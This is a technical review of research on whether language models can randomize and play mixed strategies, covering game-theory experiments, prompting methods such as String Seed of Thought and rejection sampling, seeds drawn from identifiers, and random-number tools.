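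Gemini's arguments depended on its role. As Row, it usually judged that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go after the large prize, and it chose Right. If Gemini played itself at k = 8, Row would therefore earn u almost every time, although Bottom would earn 2u. Foster notes that this fits a standard account of limited strategic thinking, in which Row expects a random opponent and Column expects a Row player who reasons that way.

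### A look inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for a cause of non-equilibrium play. They mainly studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player always scores higher by defecting, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When asked for an immediate answer, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round. Llama 3 8B almost always defected.

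The researchers then estimated what Llama would answer after each of its 32 layers. Defecting was the more likely answer for the first 24 layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent just before the last layer, which reduced it to 39 percent. The researchers could move this probability from 0 to 92.5 percent by changing one component of the activity in a single layer.

This mechanism probably doesn't explain why models fail to mix. It depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and it works against an equilibrium that is a single action. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried to steer choices in matching pennies using the same component, but this had no reliable effect. They also generated 12 games that have only a mixed equilibrium and labeled the actions "Circle" and "Square". None of the four models came near the equilibrium in any of these games, so the failure occurs even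 without cooperative wording.

### What predictability costs

Suppose k = 8 and Row always chooses Top. A Column player who knows this will choose Right and earn 2u instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5u. Row then earns u, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium.

Foster estimated what an opponent could gain by learning each model's choices, averaged over both roles and all prizes. The gain over the equilibrium payoff was 16 percent against Gemini, 21 to 26 percent against four of the other models, and 56 percent against Nemotron. Nemotron's result is probably so high because, as Column, it chose the first-listed action 95.5 percent of the time. When that action was Left and k was 8, Row could get 8u by choosing Top, more than four times the equilibrium payoff.

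In the server-inspection task of Gu and colleagues, the model guards four servers and is instructed to inspect each with equal probability, so the task measures how much protection is lost when the model fails to carry out that mix. An attacker who knows the guard's habits targets the server inspected least often, so the guard stops the attack with a probability equal to the smallest of the four inspection probabilities. The four add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1/4, and only a guard that inspects uniformly reaches that limit, stopping one attack in four. Gemini 3 Flash's choices would have stopped about one in 30, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash about one in 1,000.

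An attacker who picks one of the four servers at random succeeds 75 percent of the time against any guard, because the guard inspects only one server. Against this attacker, a guard who inspects the same server every time does as well as one who randomizes perfectly.

### When a fixed choice loses nothing

The best defense of the models' play is that both actions earn the same on average if the opponent follows the equilibrium mix, so someone who plays once may as well pick either. Foster's prompt described a one-time decision, so a single reply of "Top" isn't a mistake in itself.

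*GENSTRAT* (2026) found that a strong model can play well without randomizing as the equilibrium does. In a set of games with known equilibria, 99 percent of GPT-6 Astra's choices were actions that no alternative could beat, and its departure from equilibrium play lowered its payoff only slightly. The benchmark also had ten models play against the exact equilibrium. An equilibrium opponent never adapts, so it does not exploit a model that plays predictably.

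Always making the same choice can even be the best strategy. At k = 8, Row should choose Top whenever Column chooses Left more than one eighth of the time. Goeree and Holt's Column players chose Left 16 percent of the time, so Top earned about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74. This evidence is thin because there were only 25 Column players, and if one fewer had chosen Left, Bottom would have been slightly better. Top would also be better against Haiku as Column, but Bottom would be better against Qwen3.8 or Gemini.

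*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares people and models in rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. A player could beat each bot consistently by tracking its patterns, so players do better by learning how a bot plays than by randomizing.

The defense works only while the opponent can't anticipate the model's choice. If the opponent expects the model, playing as Row, to break the tie in favor of Top, the opponent has no reason to keep mixing. Once the opponent stops mixing, Row's two actions no longer have the same expected payoff.

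### Repeated play, many copies and informed opponents

In repeated play, an opponent can learn from earlier rounds. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had models play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves, with the history in the prompt. At temperature 0, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each alternated between heads and tails in step with their copies. Each player chose heads exactly half the time, but the player rewarded for matching won all 50 rounds. The loser's prompt included the correct payoffs and the 50/50 equilibrium.

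Temperature 0 rules out random draws, so these models could not have mixed properly in that test. But the larger models also alternated often at temperature 0.7. The opponent doesn't have to be another language model. Misaki and Akiba, for example, used rock-paper-scissors bots that had access to both players' full move history.

When a model runs as many copies, an opponent can face the same decision repeatedly even if each copy makes it only once. At k = 8, two of Foster's Row replies to the same prompt agreed at least 90 percent of the time for every model. An opponent who has met ten copies that all chose Top can be fairly confident that the eleventh will too, since an even mix would produce ten Tops in a row only about once in 1,000 tries.

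Identical copies also succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,000 guards all inspect the same server, and an attacker guesses one target and attacks it everywhere. The attacker's average success rate is still 75 percent, but the attack succeeds against either all the guards or none of them. If the guards chose independently, about 250 of them would stop the attack.

An opponent can also study the model before playing it, by sending a similar prompt to the same commercial service a few times. Foster's simulated opponent saw only five replies to each prompt from the three commercial models, and still gained 16 to 26 percent when playing against the other five replies. West and Potts instead gave their opponent the model's exact probabilities.

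The opponent may not know the exact prompt. That would hardly matter at k = 8 when these models play Row, because they chose Top under nearly every labeling and order. At k = 2, the opponent would need to know which action was listed first. Foster leaves open whether the same biases persist in real deployments, where the instructions and context would vary more than they did across these 12 variants.

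## Generating a random string and computing the choice from it

A model that always chooses the same action may still vary the text it writes before choosing. Misaki and Akiba try to use that variation with a prompting method they call String Seed of Thought. They ask the model to write a random string and then compute its action from that string. The method requires no tools, no record of earlier calls and no access to the model's logits.

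Suppose the target is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and the model writes "k7Q". The standard numeric codes for "k", "7" and "Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing 243 by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and remainders from 7 to 9 mean B, the model should choose A. If all ten remainders are equally likely across calls, it will choose A 70 percent of the time.

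The prompt lets the model choose the calculation but asks it to use the whole string and write out its steps. Misaki and Akiba warn that a reasoning model may otherwise make up a derivation that ignores the string. When the options were equally likely, the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tended to add up the character codes, as in the example. For unequal probabilities, it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies a running total by a fixed number before adding each character's code, so the result, unlike a sum, depends on the order of the characters.

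### Why weakly random characters can be enough

The characters don't have to be uniformly random. Take a string of independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.8. A choice based on a single bit misses an even split by 30 percentage points. A choice based on whether the number of 1s is even gets closer to an even split with every added bit, because each bit multiplies the remaining error by 0.6. For n bits,

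$$P(\text{even}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(-0.6)^n}{2}$$

With ten bits this is 0.503.

The calculation fails if the bits depend on one another. If a model wrote one bit and copied it nine times, the number of 1s would be 0 or 10, which is always even. Sums have a similar weakness, since every string that contains each digit from 0 to 9 exactly once has the same sum. In one of DeepSeek-R1's published examples, the string has nine digits, all different, which would happen in about one in 280 random strings of that length. One example is weak evidence, but this one resembles the evenly balanced batches of digits that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

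### What the two bounds guarantee

Misaki and Akiba prove an upper limit on the error for each kind of calculation. For sums, they assume that the characters are independent. Let M be the number of equally likely outcomes (a prime number, in the simplest version), and let t_i be the TV between the remainder of the i-th character's code and a uniform remainder. Apart from sampling noise, the error is at most

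$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2t_i$$

With two outcomes and t_i = 0.3, the limit is the 0.003 from the ten-bit example. The limit shrinks with each added character whose t_i is below one half. In 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, the remainders of nearby characters were close to independent, but Misaki and Akiba checked only pairs up to three positions apart.

For hash functions, the characters may depend on earlier ones, as they do in any text a language model writes. The proof instead assumes that every character keeps some minimum probability whatever came before it, and that someone draws the hash function at random from a suitable family. The whole string must then be hard to guess, which min-entropy measures:

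$$H_\infty = -\log_2 \max_s P(s)$$

Here P(s) is the probability that the model writes string s. Averaged over the family of hash functions, the TV from uniform is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{M \cdot 2^{-H_\infty}}$$

For ten outcomes and 20 bits of min-entropy, that is about 0.0015.

Min-entropy depends only on the most likely string, whereas ordinary entropy averages over all of them. Suppose a model writes one particular string in half its calls and otherwise picks evenly among a million others. The ordinary entropy is about 11 bits, but the min-entropy is about 1 bit. If the model always does the same calculation on the string, the most common string always leads to the same action. If that action is B, the model chooses B in at least half its calls, however long the string is.

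The guarantee for hash functions is loose at realistic string lengths. After some characters in DeepSeek-R1's strings, the least likely next character had only about a tenth of the probability it would have if all characters were equally likely. With 167 different characters and 45 characters per string, the proof limits the total variation distance for ten outcomes to about 0.14, and only for nine in ten hash functions. The real error may be much smaller. The proof also assumes a randomly drawn hash function, whereas in practice the model picks its own calculation.

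### Five models compared with a random-number generator

Misaki and Akiba tested five models in ten batches of 100 calls per target. The comparison prompt also asked for reasoning before the answer, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. The table shows the average TV for a 30/70 coin and for a choice among nine options, one with probability 0.36 and the others with 0.08 each.

| Model | Coin, plain prompt | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, with string |
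|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random-number generator | – | 0.040 | – | 0.128 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning traces, did about as well as the random-number generator. QwQ-32B's lower figure for nine options is within the variation between batches. The other three models improved a lot on the coin but still made real errors. GPT-4o's excess TV on the coin fell from 0.26 with the plain prompt to about 0.07.

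### Paraphrased prompts and pattern-finding bots

The strongest alternative to the random string for DeepSeek-R1 was a prompt ensemble, in which software varied the wording among 50 paraphrases and shuffled the order of the options. Misaki and Akiba compared the methods on 2 to 64 options. The ensemble did well when all options were equally likely but worse when one had a probability of one half or more. Shuffling averages out a preference for a label or position but doesn't stop a model from favoring the most likely option, which would explain the difference. The random string gave the best results on both kinds of target, ahead of higher temperatures and example draws in the prompt.

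Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten bots that look for patterns, with 100 games per match, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The bots saw all earlier moves by both players, while the model saw none. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero, which is what a perfect randomizer would get against any opponent. Without the string, it scored lower when prompted to play the equilibrium and lost consistently when it could choose freely.

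These bots learn only from the moves, but an opponent who knew the model and its prompt could also generate many strings in advance and look for the most common actions. Even a perfect randomizer's score would vary by about 8 points in either direction in one match, so the matches can reveal only large biases.

### Longer strings and longer traces

Longer strings contain more randomness but require more arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba had DeepSeek-R1 generate strings of set lengths for the target with nine options. TV fell from 0.45 with 8 characters to 0.22 with 16 and 0.14 with 24, then rose to 0.26 with 128. They attribute the rise to arithmetic errors. These errors would do no harm if the wrong results were spread evenly, so they must have favored some options, or the model must have taken shortcuts.

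Misaki and Akiba also had s1.1-32B, another open reasoning model, generate integers from 0 to 127. The results became much more uniform as they lengthened its reasoning trace from 512 to 30,000 tokens. In another test, the model wrote 100 strings one after another at temperature 0, with its earlier strings in the prompt. Longer traces made the combined text harder to compress, which Misaki and Akiba take as evidence that reasoning itself produces complex strings.

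A complex string can still be predictable. The digits of pi, for example, are hard to compress, but anyone can compute them. At temperature 0, apart from small differences between server runs, a fresh call with the same prompt would produce the same string and therefore the same action. Choices are independent across calls only if tokens are drawn at random, and a longer trace helps by giving those draws more chances to change the string.

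### How the calculation fails

Small models often can't carry out the procedure. On a fair coin, generating a string first raised Qwen3-1.7B's Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) from 0.021 to 0.107 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.001 to 0.007. Both models improved on the 30/70 coin, where the plain prompt had done badly. Qwen3-8B improved on all five targets, but its JS for nine options was still 0.060, compared with 0.014 for a random-number generator. Small models trained for reasoning did better, so size isn't the only factor.

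A model can also ignore most of its string. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of QwQ-32B's fair-coin replies and found that 947 of the strings began with "7". In 50 replies, the model used only the first character. Of these, 45 had strings that began with "7", and they produced 43 tails and 2 heads. This shifted the overall result by only about two percentage points, because the other replies used more of the string. If every reply had used only the first character, the coin would have landed tails nearly every time.

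Some calculations that seem to use the whole string have the same flaw. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1's rolling hash multiplied the running total by 256 before adding each character's code. If the model had then divided by any power of two up to 256 and taken the remainder, only the last character would have mattered. DeepSeek-R1 divided by 100, which avoids most of the problem. A developer could prevent such mistakes by specifying a tested calculation in the prompt or by having software do the calculation on the model's string.

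### Weaker results in later comparisons

Software can't correct for a string that hardly changes between calls. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models for random strings of 16 characters. None of the models used the 95 available characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. Uneven use of characters may not matter much when the choice is computed from a sum, but repetition across calls does. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", so half of a 16-character string could be the same in many calls.

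Guo and colleagues then tested String Seed of Thought on five models and five continuous distributions. Its samples were closer to the target distribution than those from a plain request in 19 of 25 cases, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was within the range expected from a perfect sampler in only one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method did worse than the plain request on four of the five distributions.

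Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, found mixed results with this method on 12 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They measured error as the average distance of the draws from the target distribution, divided by the width of the target's middle 90 percent. On six families of distributions, the error fell from 0.25 to 0.16 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.22 to 0.18 for Gemma 3 27B, but rose from 0.22 to 1.26 for Gemma 3 12B. The share of replies that contained a valid number also fell, from 100 to 60 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 97 to 8 percent for Qwen3-8B.

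Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the string helps only models that reliably follow the procedure. Their targets also differed from those in Misaki and Akiba's main experiments. A model can choose from a short list by finding which range a remainder falls in, but drawing from a continuous distribution may require a difficult formula. Misaki and Akiba also got modest results on continuous targets. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, DeepSeek-R1's Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while a perfect sampler's would usually be below 0.14.

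String Seed of Thought therefore works best when a strong reasoning model chooses from a short list. Even then, a developer should count how often the strings or their first few characters repeat.

### Comparing two strings

Guo and colleagues propose a fix that uses two strings. The model writes both, shuffles each, and compares them position by position, writing 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. It then reads the bits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and converts it into a draw from the target distribution.

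If the two characters at a position are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, even if some characters are more common than others. The only bias comes from ties, which count as 0. With 29 equally likely characters, 3.4 percent of comparisons would be ties, and a 1 would appear 48.3 percent of the time.

This method beat both String Seed of Thought and a plain request on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic in 24 of the 25 cases. Its average statistic was within the usual range for a perfect sampler in 12 cases, including all five for Qwen3.5-27B but none for Claude Opus 4.6. Guo and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the strings and their comparison, because the later arithmetic usually added little.

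The method's weak point is that the strings may not be independent, because the model can see the first string while it writes the second. The first bit also determines whether the fraction is below one half, so a bias in that bit isn't averaged out as it would be in a sum. Shuffling helps, but the model has to do that too. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for security, since someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings.

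### Von Neumann's method

The mathematician John von Neumann described an older way to use symmetry in 1951. To get a fair bit from a biased coin, flip it twice. If the result is heads then tails, output heads. If it is tails then heads, output tails. If both flips match, discard them and start again. When heads has probability p and the flips are independent, the two useful results are equally likely:

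$$P(HT) = p(1-p) = P(TH)$$

The resulting bit is exactly fair, even if p is unknown. Producing it takes 1/(p(1 − p)) flips on average, which is 6.25 for an 80/20 coin and 101 for a 99/1 coin. To turn fair bits into a 70/30 choice, software can compare them one by one with the binary digits of 0.7 and stop at the first difference, which takes two fair bits on average.

If the coin always lands the same way, the two flips in every pair match and the method never produces a bit. A language model can be almost this biased, as GPT-4o was on the 70/30 target. At a logit gap of 14, one fair bit would take about 1.2 million calls on average.

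The flips also have to come from separate calls. The sequences Llama 3 wrote nearly always began with heads, then tails, so applying von Neumann's method to their first two flips would produce heads at least 97.4 percent of the time. Separate calls avoid this, but they require software to collect the answers and discard the matching pairs, and that software could usually call a random-number generator instead.

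### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, combine a model's judgment with randomness from a program. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical procedure:

1. A program flips a fair coin to propose A or B.
2. The prompt describes the target, the coin and the proposed action, and asks the model to accept or reject the proposal.
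3. If the model accepts, the proposal becomes the action. If it rejects, the program makes a new proposal.

Let P(x) be the target probability of action x, Q(x) the probability that the program proposes it, and M the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). The model should accept x with probability

$$\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

For a 70/30 target and a fair coin, M is 1.4. The model should accept every proposed A and three in seven proposed Bs. Half of all proposals then result in A and 3/14 result in B, a ratio of 70 to 30.

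The model still has to make a random decision when the program proposes B, but its errors matter less. If it accepts B ten percentage points too often, the share of A falls from 70 percent to about 65. The program's coin would help even a model that never randomizes. If such a model always accepted proposals it should accept more than half the time and always rejected the others, its average error over all targets would be 0.14, compared with 0.25 if it always picked the more likely action directly.

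Llama 3.1 70B did better. Xiao and colleagues collected 100 draws for each of 101 targets, and its average error fell from 0.196 with direct requests to 0.060 with rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would average about 0.031. The error also fell for GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and in most of the comparisons it fell by more than half.

To measure how much the wording contributed, Xiao and colleagues removed the program's randomness by having it propose the same action every time. Llama's average error in its acceptance rate was 0.117, so it randomized better when deciding whether to accept a proposal than when drawing directly, though the reason is unclear. Llama often left M out of its calculation, but telling it to include M raised the error to 0.183 with a fixed proposal and to 0.073 with the full method.

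Xiao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If the model handles the certain acceptances correctly and its acceptance rate for the other action x is off by at most c, the TV is at most

$$\frac{Q(x)\,M\,c}{1 - Q(x)\,M\,c}$$

With a fair coin and a c of 0.1, this is 0.075 for a 70/30 target. The advantage nearly disappears for a 99/1 target, because the model should then accept the rare action about 1 percent of the time, which is almost the same draw as before. A program that has the target probabilities could draw the action itself, so the method is most useful when only the model can supply them.

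## Taking randomness from the prompt: seeds, timestamps and identifiers

A model can take its randomness from the prompt instead of inventing a random string. Many prompts contain a task number, timestamp or customer identifier that changes from call to call and has no bearing on the decision. If the model applies a fixed rule to that value, its choices vary with the value, even if the model itself does nothing at random.

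Suppose an agent handling task 48213 should choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It could choose A if the task number ends in 0 to 6, and B if it ends in 7, 8 or 9. Task 48213 ends in 3, so the agent chooses A. If all ten final digits are equally common, it will choose A in 70 percent of tasks.

The developer should put the rule for turning digits into choices in the prompt instead of letting the model pick one. "Choose A for 0 to 6" and "choose A for 3 to 9" both give A a probability of 70 percent, but every digit leads to A under at least one of them. A model biased toward A that reads the task number before picking a rule could therefore always pick one that gives A.

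### How identifiers fail

Suppose the software gives this agent only even task numbers, because another server handles the odd ones. The final digits are then 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and only 8 leads to B, so the agent chooses A 80 percent of the time. If it made a 50/50 choice by checking whether the number is odd or even, it would choose the same option in every task. The agent can't tell from a single task number that it only receives even ones, but a developer could by tabulating a few hundred.

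Timestamps have a different weakness, because two calls in the same second get the same timestamp and so produce the same choice. If ten calls arrive at random moments within a minute, there is about a 55 percent chance that at least two share a second. Gu and colleagues saw a similar problem when models ran code that used the current time as a seed, because nearly simultaneous calls could favor certain numbers.

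Well-spread identifiers can still produce a predictable sequence. With consecutive task numbers, the final-digit rule repeats a cycle of seven A's followed by three B's. The identifier may also matter to the decision. For example, if a company reserves numbers ending in 8 or 9 for its largest customers, those customers will always get B.

### The limit by symmetry

Copies of a model that have identical contexts and apply the same deterministic rule will act identically, however complicated the rule is. The rule can give different decisions only when its inputs differ. Random token draws may still make the copies diverge, but that variation has all the biases of ordinary sampling.

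In the absent-minded driver problem, the driver sees the same thing at both exits, so a driver following any fixed rule will act the same way at both unless some irrelevant detail, such as a clock reading, differs between them.

If two calls have the same input with probability s and independent inputs otherwise, the correlation between their choices equals s. For example, if one pair of calls in five shares a timestamp, the correlation is 0.2.

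When copies of a model need to act differently, identifiers can work better than independent draws. Suppose two copies win a prize only if one answers 0 and the other answers 1. If they get identical prompts and follow a fixed rule, they always lose. If each flips its own fair coin, they win half the time. If they have consecutive task numbers, they can win every time by answering 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.

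The phones that are out of contact with their developer could use their serial numbers in the same way. If each phone divides its serial number by 3 and shows the item when the remainder is 0, about a third of the phones will show it. But the same phones would show it at every decision. If each phone added the number of the decision to its serial number before dividing, the item would rotate among the phones.

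### Randomness as an input, and as a substitute for memory

In a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Wei Dai discusses the paper by Aumann and colleagues and writes the driver's strategy as a deterministic program. The program receives a random string at each exit and returns "exit" for one third of the possible strings, and without the strings it can only follow a fixed plan.

LessWrong users have also debated whether randomizing can ever help an agent that has no opponent. In the thread *Seq Rerun Worse Than Random*, one commenter argues that the past and future selves of an agent without perfect memory count as other agents. That would explain why the driver gains from randomness even though nobody is trying to predict what the driver will do.

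In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) defends the more general claim that even an agent that can work out the best action without effort benefits from a randomizing device if its memory is limited. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that this benefit can be very large. For any fixed number of memory states, there are learning problems where every deterministic procedure of that size is wrong almost half the time, while a randomized procedure with only two states is almost never wrong.

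A task number provides some of this benefit because the counter that issues it keeps track of how many tasks came before, so the model doesn't have to.

Icard assumes that the randomizing device takes no resources to use and has several properties, including unpredictability, independence from the state of the world, and the right long-run frequencies. He notes that an argument for randomizing may need only some of these. Identifiers can have the right frequencies even if they are predictable, which may be enough for an agent with no opponent.

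Predictability is a serious problem against an opponent, because anyone who knows the rule and the input knows the choice. If a guard picks a server based on the second in which a request arrives, an attacker can time the request. Adding a secret digit to the task number wouldn't help much. It only shifts the cycle of seven A's and three B's, and an attacker could work out the shift from ten consecutive choices.

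### Converting a supplied random number

Even with a good input, the model has to apply the rule correctly. Gu and colleagues tested this by including a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asking for a draw from a target distribution. In one example, Qwen3-32B was given 0.639 and had to choose uniformly among seven colors. It multiplied the number by 7 to get about 4.5, dropped the fraction, and chose purple, which was in position 4 counting from zero.

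The conversion is harder for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has to compute

$$x = \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$$

where u is the supplied number and Φ⁻¹(u) is the value below which a standard normal draw falls with probability u. For a mean of −23, a standard deviation of 1 and u = 0.025, Qwen3-32B correctly arrived at about −24.96.

The table shows the p-values against the target for six sizes of Qwen3, with size in billions of parameters.

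| Target | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform digit, 0 to 9 | 0.00 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Normal distribution | < 10⁻²³¹ | < 10⁻¹⁸⁵ | < 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have the same p-value for digits, 0.23, probably because they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. If so, the p-value reflects those numbers rather than any difference between the models. Sampling from the normal distribution required a model with at least 8 billion parameters.

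Larger models also followed less regular target distributions. Qwen3-32B followed one with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for "left", "right", "up" and "down", and Gemini 3.0 Pro followed a mixture of two normal distributions.

When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o make up its own number, the number was never high enough to lead to B. Supplying a number in the prompt replaces this failed step.

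### Simulating a generator

If the available identifiers are too regular, a model can use one as the seed of a pseudo-random number generator and work through the generator's steps in its reasoning trace. Gu and colleagues gave models a generator's code and a seed, but no way to run the code. Each call needed a different seed, such as the call number plus a constant. The table shows how often the model's result matched the generator's output, exactly for digits and to within 0.01 for numbers between 0 and 1.

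| Model | Digits, % correct | Numbers from 0 to 1, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 92.3 |

An accuracy above 90 percent is good enough for many purposes. If a model's result differs from the generator's in a fraction e of calls, the TV between the two outcome distributions is at most e. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's digits, that limit is 0.057, and the true distance could be much smaller if the wrong digits are spread evenly.

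Models had more trouble simulating a generator for a normal distribution. The generator has to produce two uniform numbers and combine them using the Box-Muller transform. By the second number, the generator's internal state had become very large, and the models made mistakes when multiplying large numbers. Such a mistake makes the draw wrong even if the model uses the right procedure.

Consecutive seeds can also cause trouble when the model makes no mistakes. A simple and common type of generator updates its state x by

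$$x_{\text{new}} = (a\,x + c) \bmod m$$

where a, c and m are fixed numbers. If two seeds differ by 1, the new states differ by a, apart from wrapping around at m. Consecutive task numbers therefore produce results at regular intervals, and more rounds change only the size of the interval. The frequencies may be right, but the choices aren't independent.

Letting the model choose its own seed would bring back the original bias, because models favor certain seeds. Simulating a generator also requires a long reasoning trace for every draw, which Gu and colleagues consider too much computation for agents that need to sample often.

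### Supplying a random string

Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 an externally generated random string, either the same one in every call or a new one each time, and compared the results with those from strings the model wrote itself.

New strings improved the match with the target, but when the options had unequal probabilities, the model did better with strings it wrote itself. Misaki and Akiba suggest that it writes strings whose length and type make the arithmetic easier. With a number between 0 and 1, the model only has to find the range that contains it, without first converting a string into a number.

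A supplied string is less useful if the prompt doesn't define how to use it. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a random string and asked for a response "informed by" it. They wanted varied answers to open-ended requests rather than particular frequencies. In their own method, the model lists options for one feature of the answer at a time, and a random-number generator picks among them.

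With Claude Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat requests, Geng and colleagues needed about 7 responses to match the variety of 256 written with random strings, and about 23 to match 256 written under randomly chosen personas. An arbitrary string, unlike a persona, gives the model no obvious way to change its answer.

### Varying the wording and the order of options

Software can also vary the prompt itself and let the model respond to each version. Jang and colleagues did this in their survey simulations, for cases where a researcher needs an answer from each simulated respondent and can't just ask for the overall distribution. For each call, the software randomly picked one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three ways to present the persona, giving 36 combinations.

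This reduced the average total variation distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36, without any extra calls. Asking for the distribution directly was still more accurate.

Some of the improvement could have come from adding noise, because almost any spread looks better than a single repeated answer. But the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also became more realistic. Across questions, their correlation with the gaps in the real survey rose from 0.57 to 0.68. For Qwen3-8B, the pooled answers also moved closer to the distribution the model gave when asked to describe the population, with the total variation distance falling from 0.51 to 0.29.

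In a test on 20 questions, changing only the whitespace, punctuation and opening words left the TV essentially the same, while the full method lowered it by 0.11. So putting a different task number in each prompt probably won't make a model's choices vary much unless the prompt also tells the model to use the number.

Prompt variation also has no built-in connection to a target distribution. With 36 equally likely versions of the prompt, the probability of A is

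$$P(A) = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{v=1}^{36} P(A \mid v)$$

where v is the version. If the model always gives the same answer to a given version, a 70/30 split requires about 25 of the 36 versions to lead to A, and nothing ensures that they do. Shuffling Foster's prompt variants, for example, wouldn't have changed Gemma 4's choices on the unequal targets at all, because it chose the likelier letter in every variant.

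### Training a model to use a seed

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with seed-conditioning, which puts a meaningless random string before each training example. After training, they put new random strings in the prompt and collected the models' outputs.

The experiments used small artificial tasks with many valid answers. In one, a hidden graph connects parents to children, and the model has to write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

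The models produced varied outputs even with greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely token, so the variety had to come from the seeds. Longer seeds consistently gave better scores. In Gemma 2B, an early open model from Google, temperature sampling without seeds produced almost no new valid outputs, and using seeds worked much better.

It is surprising that this works, because the researchers paired seeds with examples arbitrarily. The seeds therefore contain no information about what comes next, and a model that learned the data perfectly would ignore them. Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't understand why seeds produce meaningful variety. One of their guesses is that a seed lets the model commit to a single idea from the start, instead of computing token probabilities that cover many ideas at once.

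They also note that the method requires special training and may not work on realistic data. In a small GPT-2 model, the method's advantage over temperature sampling on two of the tasks depended on top-k truncation, which limits how much variety the token draws can add.

For mixed strategies, the main gap is that the score counts distinct valid outputs and ignores how often each one appears. Training on examples that choose A 70 percent of the time might teach a model to choose A for 70 percent of seeds, but these experiments didn't test that.

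## Calling a random-number tool

Many agents can call tools, programs that run outside the model and return their output as text. A random-number tool does the same job as a random number in the prompt, except that the model has to ask for the number. The tool takes over the part that models do worst, but an agent that wants to choose A with probability 0.7 still has to get five things right:

1. Decide to randomize. The model may settle on one action and never call the tool.
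2. Settle the probabilities. A fair draw doesn't help if the model uses 50/50 where it should use 70/30.
3. Request a number. The software may not recognize the request, or the tool may return the same number every time.
4. Map the number to an action. "Below 0.7 means A" works, but a model that picks its rule after seeing the number can steer the result.
5. Act on the result. The model may ignore an outcome or ask for another number.

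Asking for another number can greatly change the probabilities. If the model draws once more whenever the first number leads to B, the probability of A rises from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. With up to four draws, it rises to 0.99.

### Carrying out stated probabilities

Foster repeated the stated-strategy task and the matching pennies game with a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In an extra paragraph of the prompt, Foster told the model that it could request up to four numbers and decide whether and how to use them. The tool provided no advice about probabilities or thresholds.

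In the stated-strategy task, the random-number tool cut the six models' mean errors from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points to between 2.1 and 3.0 for the three commercial models and between 0.9 and 1.4 for the three open ones. A perfect sampler making the same numbers of decisions would have mean errors of about 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively, so most of the remaining error was probably sampling noise. With the tool, the models also chose rare actions about as often as they should. When the target was 1 percent, the open models chose the named letter in 0.8 to 1.0 percent of decisions.

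Four of the models requested a random number for every decision in this task, and the other two failed to request one in at most 20 of 4,320 decisions. In about 95 percent or more of its decisions, each model followed the rule of choosing the named letter if the number was below its stated probability π. Nearly all the other choices fit the rule of choosing the named letter if the number was at least 1 − π, which gives the same probability.

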